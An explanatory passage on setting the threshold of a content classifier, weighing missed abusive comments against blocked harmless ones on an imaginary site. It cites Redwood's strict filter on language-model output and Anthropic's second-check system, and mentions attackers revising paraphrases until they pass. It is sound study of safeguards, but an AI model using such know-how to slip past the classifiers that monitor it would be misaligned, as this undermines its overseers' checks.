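Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 avoids 110 misses and blocks 891 more harmless comments, or about 8 for each miss avoided. Lowering it further to 0.10 avoids another 93 misses but blocks 8,910 more harmless comments, or about 96 for each. The second step is worthwhile only if letting one abusive comment through is at least as bad as blocking about 96 harmless ones. That might be true of credible threats but probably not of rude remarks. At the lowest threshold, 91 percent of the comments the site blocks are harmless.

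The table's figures also hold only if attackers don't respond. If they revise their paraphrases until 60 of the 100 pass at the new threshold, the second step avoids only 73 misses and flags about 122 harmless comments for each miss avoided.

The Redwood team could use a much stricter threshold because the language model could write another sentence whenever the filter rejected one. They set the threshold at about 0.002, which wrongly rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences. People who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered version about 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their filter's reliability to this threshold, but caution that such a strict threshold may not work as well for other writing tasks. On the imaginary site, a filter that rejected a quarter of harmless comments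 would block almost 25,000 a day, and the site can't generate replacements.

A low threshold does less harm if the system checks flagged content more closely instead of blocking it, as Anthropic's production system does. On the site, the 0.10 threshold would send 10,833 comments a day for a second check. If a moderator spent 20 seconds on each, the checks would take about 60 hours of work a day.
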